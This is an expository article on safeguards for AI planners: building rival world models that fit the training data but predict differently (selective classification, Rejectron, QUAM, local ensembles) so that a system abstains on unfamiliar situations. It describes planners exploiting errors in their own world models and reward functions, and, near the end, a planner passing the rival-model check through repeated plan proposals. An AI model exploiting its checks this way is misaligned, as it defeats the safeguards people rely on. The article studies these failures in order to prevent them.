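# Generating rival world models before an AI acts in unfamiliar situations

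## World models, extrapolation and rival hypotheses

A world model is a learned model that predicts what will follow from an action in a given situation. AI systems that plan, from game-playing programs to household robots, use one to compare plans before acting. Such a system can fail when a plan leads to a situation its training data never covered, because many models fit the same data but disagree about the new situation. One proposed safeguard is to deliberately build rivals, which are models that fit the observed data about as well as the system's own but predict something different for the intended action. If a rival predicts a disaster, the system has a reason for abstention, which means declining to predict or act, usually in order to ask, test or stop.

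### How a planner uses a world model

The term "world model" has no settled meaning. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, applies it to any learned representation that captures enough of an environment to support understanding, prediction or decisions. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, uses it to mean a compressed model of how the physical world changes state, built with finite computing resources. Planning needs a narrower kind of model, which Zhu calls an action-conditioned dynamics model and writes as *p*(*o*ₜ₊₁ | *h*ₜ, *a*ₜ). This is the probability of the next observation *o*ₜ₊₁, given the history *h*ₜ of observations and actions and the next action *a*ₜ. Developers fit the model by adjusting its parameters to maximize the probability it assigns to the transitions in their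 recordings.

Planning then becomes a search. The planner proposes sequences of actions, runs each one through the model, and scores the predicted result, for instance by its distance from a goal. A common search procedure, the cross-entropy method, draws a few hundred random sequences, keeps the small fraction with the best scores, draws the next batch from around those, and repeats this perhaps thirty times. The system usually executes only the first action of the best sequence, then plans again from what it observes. Replanning corrects many small errors, but it does little for a robot that has already waited too long to brake.

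The model is fitted to recordings from certain places and usually checked on held-out data from the same places, so neither step shows how well it predicts elsewhere. Predicting situations unlike those in the data is called extrapolation. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed this danger as one of five practical accident risks. They warned of "silent and unpredictable bad decisions" on unfamiliar inputs and gave the example of a cleaning robot that uses strategies learned in an office on a factory floor.

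### A robot, a shiny floor and a glass door

Suppose a robot has stopped from 1 m/s 200 times, always on matt floors, and has needed 0.3 m each time. It is now crossing a shiny floor at that speed towards a glass door, and plans to brake 0.8 m before the door. Three models are available.

- **Model A:** stopping distance depends on speed alone. It predicts 0.3 m, which leaves half a metre to spare.
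- **Model B:** stopping distance also depends on grip, which shine signals. It predicts 1.5 m.
- **Model C:** a copy of A until today, when the brakes fail.

Stopping distance equals *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is the speed and *a* the deceleration, so B implies that the shiny floor has a fifth of the usual grip. The robot would reach the glass still moving at nearly 0.7 m/s if B is right, and at close to full speed if C is right.

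Models A, B and C reproduce the 200 stops equally well. The hypothesis class is the set of models that a learner can consider. Suppose it contains A, B, C and a fourth model that predicts every stop takes half a metre. The version space is the part of that class consistent with the data. The first stop removed the fourth model from the version space, and the other 199 stops removed nothing.

Weights on the models behave the same way. The prior is the weight given to a hypothesis before the data are seen, and the posterior is the weight after. Bayes' rule connects them:

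P(A | data) / P(B | data) = [P(data | A) / P(data | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

Because A and B make the same predictions for matt floors, the first ratio on the right equals 1. The posterior odds therefore equal the prior odds, and two million more stops on matt floors would not change them. Any preference for A over B has to come from the prior, often through an Occam penalty, which is any rule that gives less weight to more complicated hypotheses. Such rules matter most for C, a contrived rival that fits the data only through an arbitrary exception made for the case at hand.

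The robot's uncertainty between A and B is epistemic, meaning that it comes from not knowing which model is right and that more data could reduce it. One trial stop on an open stretch of shiny floor would reduce it considerably. If the robot's stopping point on matt floors varied by a centimetre or so, that would be a different kind of uncertainty, and further stops would measure the variation without removing it.

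An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task, whose disagreement signals uncertainty. A robot that carried both A and B would get predictions of 0.3 m and 1.5 m and could slow down. But an ensemble trained in the ordinary way might consist of five near-copies of A, because shine never varied in the data and every learning method has an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some of the models that fit over others. Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019) show this effect with a toy experiment in *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*. They trained twenty networks on noisy points from a sine curve, taken from two intervals with a gap between them. The predictions fanned out beyond the outer edges of the data, but the networks agreed more strongly inside the gap, which also contained no data. Agreement within an ensemble is therefore weak evidence that the data determine the prediction.

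### Underspecification

Underspecification occurs when many models fit the data equally well but differ elsewhere. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a whole training pipeline underspecified if it could return many predictors with similar accuracy on held-out data. They present evidence that these predictors are not interchangeable, although developers tend to treat them as if they were.

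Its simplest example is an epidemic. In the standard model, β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and *D* is the number of days they stay infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/*D*, so early case counts determine only that difference, not β and *D* separately. For example, β = 0.3 with *D* = 10 and β = 0.7 with *D* = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 a day, and so the same early curve. But by the textbook formula, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic and under 5% at the peak of the second. D'Amour and colleagues show two fits to identical early data whose predicted peaks differ by orders of magnitude. The fit their procedure returned depended on the starting value of *D*. They had generated the data from this same model, so the hypothesis class included the true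 answer.

The same thing happens in networks of practical size. The team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on the ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. Accuracy on heavily pixelated versions of those images averaged about 20%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's score on the ordinary images was a poor guide to its score on the corrupted ones. The spread varied with the kind of corruption, and was only 0.3 points for changes in brightness.

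Another of their measurements bears more directly on whether disagreement can serve as a warning. Pairs of these networks gave different answers on 51% of the images in ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar classes of object in unusual settings, against about 25% of the ordinary test images from the classes that the two collections share. Overall accuracy on ObjectNet hardly varied from seed to seed, so comparing total scores would have missed most of this disagreement. Some of the increase arises because networks that are wrong three times in four have many more ways to differ.

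A case closer to the robot's comes from medical imaging. Ten networks for detecting eye disease differed only in how their final training stage began. Two of them predicted probabilities that matched actual disease rates almost equally well on the four camera types in the training data, but how well they matched differed markedly on a fifth type that was absent from training.

None of these networks plans anything. D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge that changing the seed explores only a small part of the models that fit, so their figures, if anything, understate how much those models differ. They also distinguish underspecification from cases where the wrong cue helps a model predict the training data. One skin-cancer classifier, for example, relied on the ink with which surgeons had marked suspicious lesions. Rival models are poorly suited to catching this problem, because every accurate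 model of such data will use the ink and they will all fail together when it is gone.

### Why planning makes matters worse

A planner chooses which situations to enter by their predicted results. Suppose the robot could also take a longer route over matt floor. If its model overestimates how well the robot will do on shiny floors, the planner picks the short route and the robot hits the glass door. An underestimate would make the planner pick the longer route, which only adds a few seconds. Choosing by predicted value therefore makes the planner more likely to act on overestimates than on underestimates.

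Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, a name introduced by Smith and Winkler in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). In one of their examples, quoted in the online entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all truly worth zero, and each has an unbiased estimate with a standard deviation of one. The option with the highest estimate is overestimated by 0.85 on average. Smith and Winkler recommended Bayesian corrections that lower such estimates. The bias grows with the number of options. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives it as about σ√(2 ln *N*) for *N* equally good candidates with independent Gaussian errors with standard deviation σ. For the 9,000 candidates that a standard planner examines, the bias is roughly four times σ, although the errors of neighbouring plans are hardly independent.

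*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* calls a planner that uses a learned world model "an adversarial consumer of its own model". *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formalizes this idea by defining a model as exploitable if it ranks some policy π above another policy π′ while the real environment ranks π′ above π. In the example, A ranks late braking above early braking because late braking saves time, but if B is true, the real order is the reverse. The paper proves that once the set of policies is rich enough, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies as the environment does, or either the model or the environment makes all policies equally good. The proof shows that such a pair of policies exists, but not how large the loss would be or how likely a planner is to find the pair. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which the loss stays below a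 chosen bound.

Searching longer with a world model can produce plans that fail more often, even as their predicted results improve. Tian, Wen and Li (November 2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, used the cross-entropy method to plan with published world models and executed the current plan after every round of search. On a task of steering through a door in a wall, success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost, which the search tries to minimise, kept falling. In seven of thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, the final plans failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems that an earlier round had solved.

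The model's output gave almost no sign that a plan would fail. Predicted cost separated failing plans from working ones no better than chance, and on the door task the predicted end point of nearly every failing plan lay as close to the training data as a real image would. A plan can therefore leave the region where the model is accurate while its predicted course still resembles the training data. Restricting the robot's actions to the range seen in training removed only some of these failures.

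Planners exploit learned reward functions in a similar way, and good scores on held-out data don't prevent this. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) describes a reward function with 88% held-out accuracy whose ranking of the planner's own proposals correlated at only 0.07 with the true ranking.

Evidence that these findings generalize is mixed. Six of Tian and colleagues' thirteen combinations lost at most 8% of the problems they had solved. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compares planners that search in different ways and finds all of them too optimistic by nearly the same amount. The purely gradient-based planner was the least optimistic when planning 10 steps ahead and the most optimistic at 20 and 30, though by small margins. A hybrid of gradient steps and random sampling showed no evidence of exploiting the model more than sampling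 alone. Jia and colleagues' results help to explain the variation. On a block-pushing task, most failures occurred because the planner never tried a known good plan that the model would have rated above the one chosen. On a set of robot-arm tasks, the planner's cost measure separated successes from failures well when applied to real outcomes (0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) but barely at all when applied to predicted ones (0.54). On those tasks, a search four times larger lowered the predicted cost on 108 of 112 tasks without reliably raising success.

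They then degraded the block-pushing model by storing its numbers at lower precision, changing nothing else. For one of the two models tested, the share of failures in which the model ranked a bad plan above a good one rose from 22% to 80% at the first reduction in precision. It eventually reached 100% for both. Exploitation seems to become serious when the model's errors are large compared with the real difference between good and bad plans. One would expect errors that large on an unfamiliar floor.

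### Keeping several hypotheses in play

The advice to consider more than one explanation is much older than machine learning. In *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses*, published in 1890, the American geologist T. C. Chamberlin warned that an investigator soon develops "parental affection" for a first explanation and starts to force the facts to fit it. Chamberlin's remedy was to develop several hypotheses and favour none. Chamberlin expected several to survive, and attributed the basins of the Great Lakes partly to old river valleys, partly to ice and partly to a sagging crust. John R. Platt's 1964 *Science* article "Strong inference", which quoted Chamberlin, emphasised elimination. It recommended listing the alternatives, running an experiment designed to exclude at least one, and starting again with what remains. The trial stop on an open stretch of shiny floor is an experiment of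 Platt's kind, but only someone who already has B in mind would think of it.

The robot can consider B in several ways. Once it has chosen a braking point, it can search before acting for a model that fits all 200 stops but predicts broken glass. Its developers can instead create rivals in advance by training a set of networks to agree on matt floors and differ on others. A more cautious design acts on whichever plausible model predicts the worst outcome, so it brakes at least 1.5 m from the door for as long as B remains plausible. A language model can write the rivals, drawing on what people have written about polished floors. Designers can also do without rivals and have the robot slow down on any surface it does not know. Any method that uses rivals needs grounds for ignoring C, which could be rewritten to predict a crash at every door on every day. Such a method also protects the robot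 only if the rivals include something like B.

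## Searching for a contradicting model at the moment of decision

The robot approaching the glass door has only one prediction to check: that it will stop within 0.3 m. Just before it acts, it can search directly for a model that fits the 200 recorded stops but predicts it will go through the glass. It doesn't need to list every possibility its data leave open.

The main reason to search specifically for models that contradict a prediction is that a random sample can easily miss them. Suppose 1% of the posterior weight lies on models that predict a crash. An ensemble of five models drawn at random from the posterior will contain none of them 95% of the time. An aimed search doesn't depend on drawing one by chance. It can also give the AI a reason to go ahead. If the search covers the whole hypothesis class and no contradicting model fits the data, then the data determine the prediction, at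 least within that class.

### Forcing the opposite answer

The idea comes from selective classification, the study of classifiers that may decline to answer, which goes back to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition. A selective classifier combines a classifier *h* with a rule that selects which inputs *h* will answer. Its coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and its risk is its average error on those inputs.

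If the data contain no noise and the hypothesis class includes the truth, a learner never makes a mistake if it answers only when every hypothesis in the version space (those that fit all the training data) gives the same answer. With noise, even the best hypothesis will usually get some training examples wrong. In *Agnostic Selective Classification* (2011), El-Yaniv and Wiener therefore keep every hypothesis whose training error is within a set margin of the lowest, and answer only where all of these agree.

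There may be infinitely many such hypotheses, but one refit is enough to check them. Let *ĥ* be the hypothesis with the lowest training error. To test an input *x*, force the learner to give the opposite answer there, refit it to the data, and call the result *h̃*. The "disbelief index" is the rise in training error:

D(*x*) = R̂(*h̃*) − R̂(*ĥ*)

R̂ is the share of training examples that a hypothesis gets wrong. A large index means the learner can give the opposite answer only by getting many training examples wrong, which is a reason to trust the original answer. A small index means the data hardly constrain the answer, so the classifier abstains. One refit is enough because *h̃* fits better than any other hypothesis that gives the opposite answer, so if *h̃* falls outside the margin, all the others do too.

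The robot's question can take the same form: will it stop within 0.8 m? Model A predicts that it will on the shiny floor. Requiring the opposite prediction gives model B, which still reproduces all 200 stops, so the index is 0 and the robot abstains. On a matt floor, a model that depends only on speed and floor can't make the opposite prediction without contradicting all 200 stops, so the index is 1 and the robot brakes as planned. Contrived rivals like model C would ruin this test on any floor, unless the hypothesis class excludes them or penalizes them heavily.

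El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, their classifier gives the same answer as the best hypothesis in the class on every input it answers. They assume that the training examples are independent draws from one distribution and that the class has a finite VC dimension *d*, the largest number of inputs that members of the class can label in every possible combination. Coverage also approaches 100% as the data grow if two more conditions hold. The first, the Bernstein condition, roughly requires any hypothesis with nearly the lowest error to agree with the best one on nearly all inputs. The second requires the region of disagreement to grow slowly as the margin widens.

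Gelbhart and El-Yaniv (2017), in *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient*, removed the Bernstein condition by using a tighter margin. If several hypotheses are equally good on the training distribution, as A and B are on matt floors, their classifier must agree with all of them wherever it answers. The paper also shows that a system can learn by asking for the correct answer exactly where it would otherwise abstain, and that the rate at which abstentions shrink determines how many questions this saves. For the robot, asking would mean making the trial stop on an open stretch of shiny floor.

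The guarantee of agreement with the best hypothesis holds for any input, even an unfamiliar one like a shiny floor, because it requires only that the learner kept that hypothesis. The coverage guarantee holds only for inputs like the training data, so the classifier might abstain on every shiny floor, which would be the right result here. But the best hypothesis is only the one in the class that does best on the training distribution, and it can be badly wrong elsewhere if the class doesn't contain the truth.

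The margin in the proof is also very wide. It equals

4√(2(*d* ln(2*em*/*d*) + ln(8/δ)) / *m*)

for *m* training examples. With *d* = 2, δ = 5% and the robot's 200 stops, this comes to about 1.7. Two error rates can't differ by more than 1, so a robot that followed the theory to the letter would always abstain. Bringing the margin down to 0.1 would take about 96,000 examples.

In their experiments, El-Yaniv and Wiener instead ranked the test inputs by disbelief index and rejected those with the lowest index first. They used linear support vector machines, which separate two classes with a flat boundary. To force an answer on a test input, they added it to the training data with the opposite label and ten times the combined weight of all the other examples. The index was noisy, so they computed it on 11 resampled versions of the training data and took the median.

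They compared this with the usual practice of rejecting the inputs closest to the boundary, on six sets of medical data with 100 training examples each. The forced-answer method did better on five and about equally well on the sixth. On the Pima diabetes data, the usual method's error never fell below 8%, however many cases it rejected, while the forced-answer method's error fell steadily to zero. The test cases came from the same datasets as the training cases, so these results don't show how well the method works when extrapolating.

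They do suggest that a refit carries information that a model's own confidence lacks. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) split the gap between a real selective classifier and one that would reject its own mistakes first into five parts: noise in the labels, limits of the model class, wrong ranking of the inputs, small samples, and a remainder that includes changes in the data. Rescaling a model's confidence scores rarely narrows this gap because it leaves the order of the inputs almost unchanged, but a refit for each input can change that order.

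### Rejectron: finding rivals for a batch of inputs

El-Yaniv and Wiener check inputs one at a time. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, search for rivals that contradict a classifier on many new inputs at once, and those inputs can come from anywhere. Their algorithm, Rejectron, takes *n* labelled training examples and *n* unlabelled test inputs.

1. Train a classifier *h* on the training examples.
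2. Find another classifier in the class that agrees with *h* on the training examples and disagrees with it on as many of the remaining test inputs as possible.
3. Reject every input on which the two differ.
4. Repeat from step 2, and stop when no such classifier disagrees with *h* on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs.

An ordinary learning program can carry out step 2. It trains on an artificial dataset in which each training example appears *n* + 1 times with the label *h* gives it, and each remaining test input appears once with the opposite of *h*'s label. Because of the repetition, a single disagreement with *h* on the training data outweighs disagreements on all the test inputs. Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there can be at most 1/ε rounds, or 20 if ε is 5%.

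To prove that this works, suppose *h* were still wrong on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs after the last round. The true rule agrees with *h* on the training data, where *h* makes no mistakes, and would disagree with it on those test inputs. The true rule would therefore have qualified as a rival in step 2, and the algorithm would not have stopped. The proof assumes that the true rule is in the class being searched, but the search doesn't have to find it. It also assumes that the correct answer for a given input is the same in training and in use.

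#### Learning an interval

Suppose the task is to learn an interval on a line, where points inside are positive and points outside are negative. The training data contain positives at 4, 5 and 7 and negatives at 0, 2, 9 and 12, so the true interval must begin between 2 and 4 and end between 7 and 9. If *h* is the interval from 4 to 7, the rival that disagrees with it most while still fitting the training data runs from just above 2 to just below 9. Rejectron rejects the test inputs between 2 and 4 and between 7 and 9, where the two intervals disagree, and classifies the rest correctly.

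Now suppose all the training examples are negative, at the whole numbers from 1 to 10, and *h* answers "negative" everywhere. The true interval could lie in any gap between neighbouring examples, or beyond either end. A learner can't tell from the training data alone which of these regions contains the interval, and rejecting inputs in all of them would mean rejecting almost every future input.

Suppose there are 100 test inputs, with 60 between 3 and 4 and four in each of the other ten gaps, counting the open ends. With ε at 5%, the first rival is an interval that covers the 60, and Rejectron rejects that gap. Any further rival could contradict *h* on only four inputs, because an interval that spanned two gaps would contain a training example. Four is below the 5% threshold, so the algorithm stops, and *h* makes at most four mistakes on the remaining inputs.

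The method needs unlabelled test inputs because, if a learner uses only the training data to decide when to abstain, an adversary can look for one input it answers incorrectly and repeat that input endlessly. A learner that also sees the test inputs can detect when unexpectedly many of them depend on one unsettled question.

#### How strong the guarantee is

Goldwasser and colleagues measure how often *h* answers a test input wrongly and how often it rejects a new input from the training distribution. They can't limit rejections on the test inputs themselves, since rejecting them all may be right if they are entirely unfamiliar. Both measures are of order √(*d*/*n*), ignoring logarithmic factors. For intervals, where *d* is 2, their formula with 10,000 examples of each kind and a 5% chance of failure gives an error of at most 26% and a rejection rate of at most 13%. With a million of each,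 these limits fall to about 3% and 1.5%.

In ordinary noise-free learning, where test and training inputs come from the same distribution, the error falls faster, at a rate of *d*/*n*. Halving it then takes about twice as much data, rather than the roughly four times as much needed at the slower rate of √(*d*/*n*). For some classes, no learner can improve on the slower rate by more than a constant factor, even with unlimited unlabelled test inputs.

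Noise sets a further limit. If the best classifier in the class is wrong a fraction η of the time on both distributions, no method can guarantee that both the error and the rejection rate fall below √(η/8). Rejectron comes close to a limit of this order. When η is 2%, √(η/8) is 5%. Cutting η a hundredfold, to 0.02%, lowers this limit only tenfold, to 0.5%.

One version of the guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the test inputs after inspecting *h*. Planning is somewhat similar, because a planner favours situations where its model is too optimistic. The hundreds of plans it considers also supply unlabelled inputs. For a single action, such as braking now on this floor, the input is a real situation, so the method could apply fairly directly. Later steps of a plan are harder, because their situations are the model's own predictions and the robot may never meet them.

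The experiments support the method less strongly than the theory does. Goldwasser and colleagues trained classifiers on eight lower-case letters and tested them on mixtures that included either capitals or thousands of nearly identical copies of letters the classifier had got wrong. Their method made few errors and rejected few ordinary letters. SelectiveNet, a network that learns when to abstain without using test inputs, did very well on the capitals but misclassified the copied letters.

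However, they ran the simplest form of a variant called URejectron, which looks for pairs of classifiers that agree on the training inputs and disagree on the test inputs. This form amounts to training one model to tell training inputs from test inputs. Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, added a similar test with handwritten digits. The classifier was trained on 0 to 5, and most of the inputs it rejected were digits from 6 to 9. These results favour using unlabelled test inputs, but the experiments didn't test the search for rivals.

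Rejectron also needs a subroutine that finds the best-fitting classifier, which can be very hard to compute. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gave the first complete algorithms for the same problem whose running time stays manageable as the number of input features grows, for classes of classifiers such as those that divide the inputs with a flat boundary. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) continues this work with an algorithm that fits a classifier by polynomial regression, then filters the inputs by comparing the training and test samples.

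#### From single answers to sequences of actions

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron to a system that takes a sequence of actions, which it learns by imitating an expert. The system has recordings of the expert's situations and actions in a training environment. It has only the situations from the new environment, for instance dashcam footage from another city without the steering commands. The system follows one policy that fits the recordings and runs a small set of "validators" alongside it, which are other policies that also fit the recordings. It stops at the first situation where any validator would act differently from the policy it is following.

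Running Rejectron separately at each of *H* steps would require a number of recordings that grows with *H*². Goel and colleagues avoid this by checking the whole sequence at once. They prove that 20 validators are enough to miss at most 5% of departures, however long the task and however many policies there are. In the proof, *K* validators and one challenger are drawn at random from the same distribution over policies that fit, so the challenger is the first to depart from the main policy with probability at most 1/(*K* + 1). A result from game theory then shows that validators can be chosen so that this bound holds for every policy that fits, including the expert's.

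The guarantee covers only penalties incurred before the system stops, and the framework assigns no penalty to stopping. That suits a car that can pull over, but not a robot already sliding towards glass. The method also assumes that the expert has visited the new environment, but the robot at the glass door has no footage of anyone braking on a shiny floor. Finally, it assumes that the expert would act the same way in the same situation in the old and new environments.

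### QUAM: searching inside a neural network

Nobody can search every large neural network that fits the data. In *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models*, Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023) instead search locally for a rival, adjusting a trained network until its prediction on the input in question contradicts the original one. They call the method QUAM and the rival an "adversarial model".

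Let *w* be the parameters of the trained network and *w̃* those of a candidate rival. QUAM looks for the rival that solves

maximise D(*p*(*y* | *x*, *w*), *p*(*y* | *x*, *w̃*)) subject to log *p*(*w* | data) − log *p*(*w̃* | data) ≤ γ

The function D measures how much the two predictions for the input *x* differ. The slack γ limits how much less probable the rival may be than the original network, given the data. If the prior favours simple models, γ also acts as a form of Occam penalty.

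A method from optimization theory, the penalty method, handles the constraint. The program starts from the original network and minimises

−D + *c* × (training loss of the rival − training loss of the original − γ)

It then increases *c*, which penalises a poor fit more heavily, and minimises again. Of the candidates within the limit, it keeps the one that disagrees most.

In this form γ applies to the average loss per training example, so how strict a given value is depends on the amount of data. With a logarithmic loss and 200 examples, a γ of 0.01 allows a rival that makes the data about seven times less probable than the original. With a million examples, the same γ allows a rival that makes the data less probable by a factor of *e* to the power of 10,000. A value that is strict for the robot would be extremely lax for a large image dataset.

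Schweighofer and colleagues found that repeated searches tended to find similar rival models, so they run a separate search for each possible answer, pushing the network towards that answer. A classifier with 1,000 classes therefore needs 1,000 searches. A world model has no list of classes, but its designers could aim the search at specific outcomes, such as the robot touching the door.

#### Weighing the rivals

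Finding a rival model doesn't show how seriously to take it. QUAM's final output is a measure of epistemic uncertainty, the average disagreement between the original network and all possible models, weighted by their posterior probability. Researchers usually estimate such an average by sampling models from the posterior, but this can easily miss rare models that disagree strongly.

Suppose again that 1% of the posterior weight lies on models that predict a crash. These models give a crash a 99% chance, the original model gives it 1%, and all other models agree with the original. Schweighofer and colleagues measure disagreement by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is about 4.5 between each crash-predicting model and the original, so the true average over the posterior is 0.045. Five random draws will usually include none of the crash-predicting models and give an estimate of zero.

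Importance sampling corrects this by drawing the important models more often and then reducing their weight. If half the draws come from the rivals, each rival's disagreement is multiplied by 0.01/0.5, or 1/50. The expected result is still 0.045, but five draws now miss the rivals only once in 32 times. An aimed search therefore need not exaggerate the uncertainty if the weights are right. QUAM approximates the weights from each model's training loss, scaled by a setting that the user chooses.

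#### Results on images

On a toy problem small enough to compute the uncertainty almost exactly, QUAM came closest to the correct answer. Ensembles and other standard methods missed uncertainty far from the boundary between the classes. Schweighofer and colleagues attribute this to ordinary training, which first learns the input features that best predict the answer, so separately trained networks tend to rely on the same ones. The five near-copies of A would be an example of such networks.

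Their larger tests used networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. ImageNet-O contains photographs of objects outside these classes, chosen because ordinary classifiers confidently misidentify them. ImageNet-A contains photographs of objects from these classes that ordinary classifiers get wrong. In the first three rows of the table below, a score is the probability that a method assigns more uncertainty to an unfamiliar or misclassified image than to an ordinary or correctly classified one, so 0.5 is chance. The last row gives the average accuracy as the classifier abstains on more and more of its least certain images.

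| Test | Single network's own uncertainty | Ensemble of retrained last layers | Ensemble of whole networks | QUAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting ImageNet-O | 0.626 | 0.562 | 0.709 | 0.753 |
| Detecting ImageNet-A | 0.792 | 0.686 | 0.874 | 0.872 |
| Detecting misclassified images | 0.867 | 0.657 | 0.780 | 0.904 |
| Accuracy with abstention | 0.958 | 0.911 | 0.950 | 0.969 |

QUAM had the best score on every test except ImageNet-A, where it tied with the ensemble of whole networks. With smaller networks trained on handwritten digits, it beat an ensemble at detecting four kinds of unfamiliar image, by 0.004 to 0.013.

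The comparison with the retrained last layers is the most informative because QUAM also changed only the last layer, so both methods had the same parameters to work with. Retraining the layer scored 0.562 on ImageNet-O, while searching for disagreement scored 0.753. This is good evidence that the aim of the search matters, not just the number of models. A score of 0.753 still means that QUAM puts an ordinary image and an unfamiliar one in the wrong order about a quarter of the time.

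Restricting the search to the last layer also limits what it can find, because that layer only combines features that the rest of the network has already learned. Schweighofer and colleagues justify the restriction with earlier evidence that ImageNet classifiers learn the useful features even when their predictions rely on misleading ones. But little in the robot's data would train a network to detect shine. If the network has no feature for shine, no change to the last layer will produce model B.

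*Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models in Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) suggests that the results depend on which alternative the search targets. The paper adapts QUAM to programs that outline structures in medical images, where a rival model has to produce a different outline. Of three ways to choose that outline, slightly shrinking or enlarging the program's own outline consistently worked best. More search steps also improved the results, so a search cut short to save time will miss some of the uncertainty.

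### Local ensembles: a cheaper approximation

Madras and colleagues' method, local ensembles, finds changes to a trained network that barely affect its fit to the data. It does this once, rather than searching again for each input. For a new input, it then measures how much those changes would alter the prediction.

Suppose the robot's model predicts a stopping distance of 0.3 × (1 + *k* × shine) metres, where shine is 0 for a matt floor and 1 for a shiny one. Model A has *k* = 0 and model B has *k* = 4. Changing *k* doesn't affect the fit, because shine was 0 in every recorded stop. On a matt floor it doesn't affect the prediction either, so the score is 0. On the shiny floor each unit of *k* adds 0.3 m, so the score is 0.3, and the robot can tell from this that its data don't determine the stopping distance there.

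In a real network, the program looks at the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction of parameter space. It finds the *m* most sharply curved directions and treats all the others as flat. The score for an input *x* is

E(*x*) = ‖Uᵀ*g*(*x*)‖

where *g*(*x*) is the gradient of the prediction with respect to the parameters, and the columns of U are the flat directions. Madras and colleagues prove that, for small changes, this score is proportional to the standard deviation of the predictions across networks scattered at random along those directions. The expensive part, finding the curved directions, happens only once. Each later check needs one gradient and a projection.

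On four small datasets, the scores tracked the spread of real ensembles of twenty networks, with correlations between 0.50 and 0.87. In a harder test, Madras and colleagues trained networks on photographs of celebrities in which the label, such as "male", always coincided with another attribute, such as wearing glasses. The data therefore couldn't show which of the two the network was meant to recognise.

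When the two attributes didn't match, the networks were wrong between 90% and 98% of the time. These images are clear cases of the underspecification that local ensembles are meant to detect, but the method detected them with mixed success. The better of two versions of the score for each task reached 0.770 and 0.684 on two of the tasks but only 0.519 and 0.582 on the other two (0.5 is chance). The version that reached 0.770 fell below chance on the two tasks where the other version did better.

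The method examines only small changes to a single network. Madras and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't fully replace an ensemble, whose members can fit the data in quite different ways. The score also measures only sensitivity, so in the robot's case it shows that *k* is undetermined, but not that *k* might be as large as 4 or that this would cause a collision. A full search would produce the rival model itself, which the robot's operators could examine and test.

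### The cost of checking each decision

An aimed search has to start again for every decision. El-Yaniv and Wiener refit their classifier 11 times for each test input, which they acknowledge takes much longer than measuring the distance to the boundary. Schweighofer and colleagues also describe QUAM as computationally demanding. But training one more member of an ensemble took more computing than running QUAM on all of ImageNet-O and ImageNet-A, even with 1,000 searches per image. QUAM also outperformed dropout, which switches off parts of a network at random and needs little computing, when both were limited to the same small amount of computing and QUAM searched only the most likely classes.

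How practical the search is therefore depends on how many decisions there are and how quickly they come. A hospital that screens a few hundred scans a day could run a search for each one. The robot travels a metre during a one-second search, so it would not have time to check each of the 9,000 candidate plans that a standard planner considers. It could instead check only the plan it has chosen, or use a quick score such as local ensembles to decide when to run a full search.

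Some recent work tries to describe all the plausible models at once. In *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*, Löhr, Mohr and colleagues (2025) call a model plausible if the probability it gives the data is at least a chosen fraction of the probability the best-fitting model gives. Their prediction is the full range of answers from the plausible models. A and B make the data equally probable, so the robot's range would include both 0.3 m and 1.5 m whatever the fraction. In practice, Löhr and colleagues approximate the range with specially trained ensembles, which again might not contain B. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) keeps the same definition but aims to compute the ranges without retraining, for models so large that training several copies is impractical.

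A planner could also get past this kind of check through repeated attempts. If the search finds a rival model that predicts a crash, the planner proposes its next best plan and the search runs again. This wouldn't weaken an exhaustive search, but a local search sometimes misses a rival that exists. The more plans the planner proposes, the more likely one is to pass only because the search missed a rival. The optimizer's curse therefore affects the safeguard too. Having the robot stop or ask for help after a set number of attempts would reduce the danger.

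## Training a diverse set of models in advance

Searching for a rival model takes a lot of computation, and developers can do most of it before deployment instead of leaving it until the robot is already moving towards the door. They train several models that all fit the recorded stops but make different predictions for shiny floors. The robot then only has to run each model and compare the answers. To make the models disagree about the right conditions, the developers need examples of those conditions, but not of the outcomes. Camera footage of the building with the polished floors would be enough, even if no robot has ever braked there.

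### Early attempts to make ensembles extrapolate differently

Most older methods for building diverse ensembles rewarded models for differing on the training data. This makes diversity conflict with accuracy, and it doesn't encourage the models to differ where there is no data. Ross, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, instead penalised pairs of models that respond to the same changes in the input. For each training example, their program computes the gradient of each model's prediction with respect to the input, which is the direction of change that raises the prediction fastest. It then adds the squared cosine of the angle between each pair of gradients to the training loss. This penalty is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

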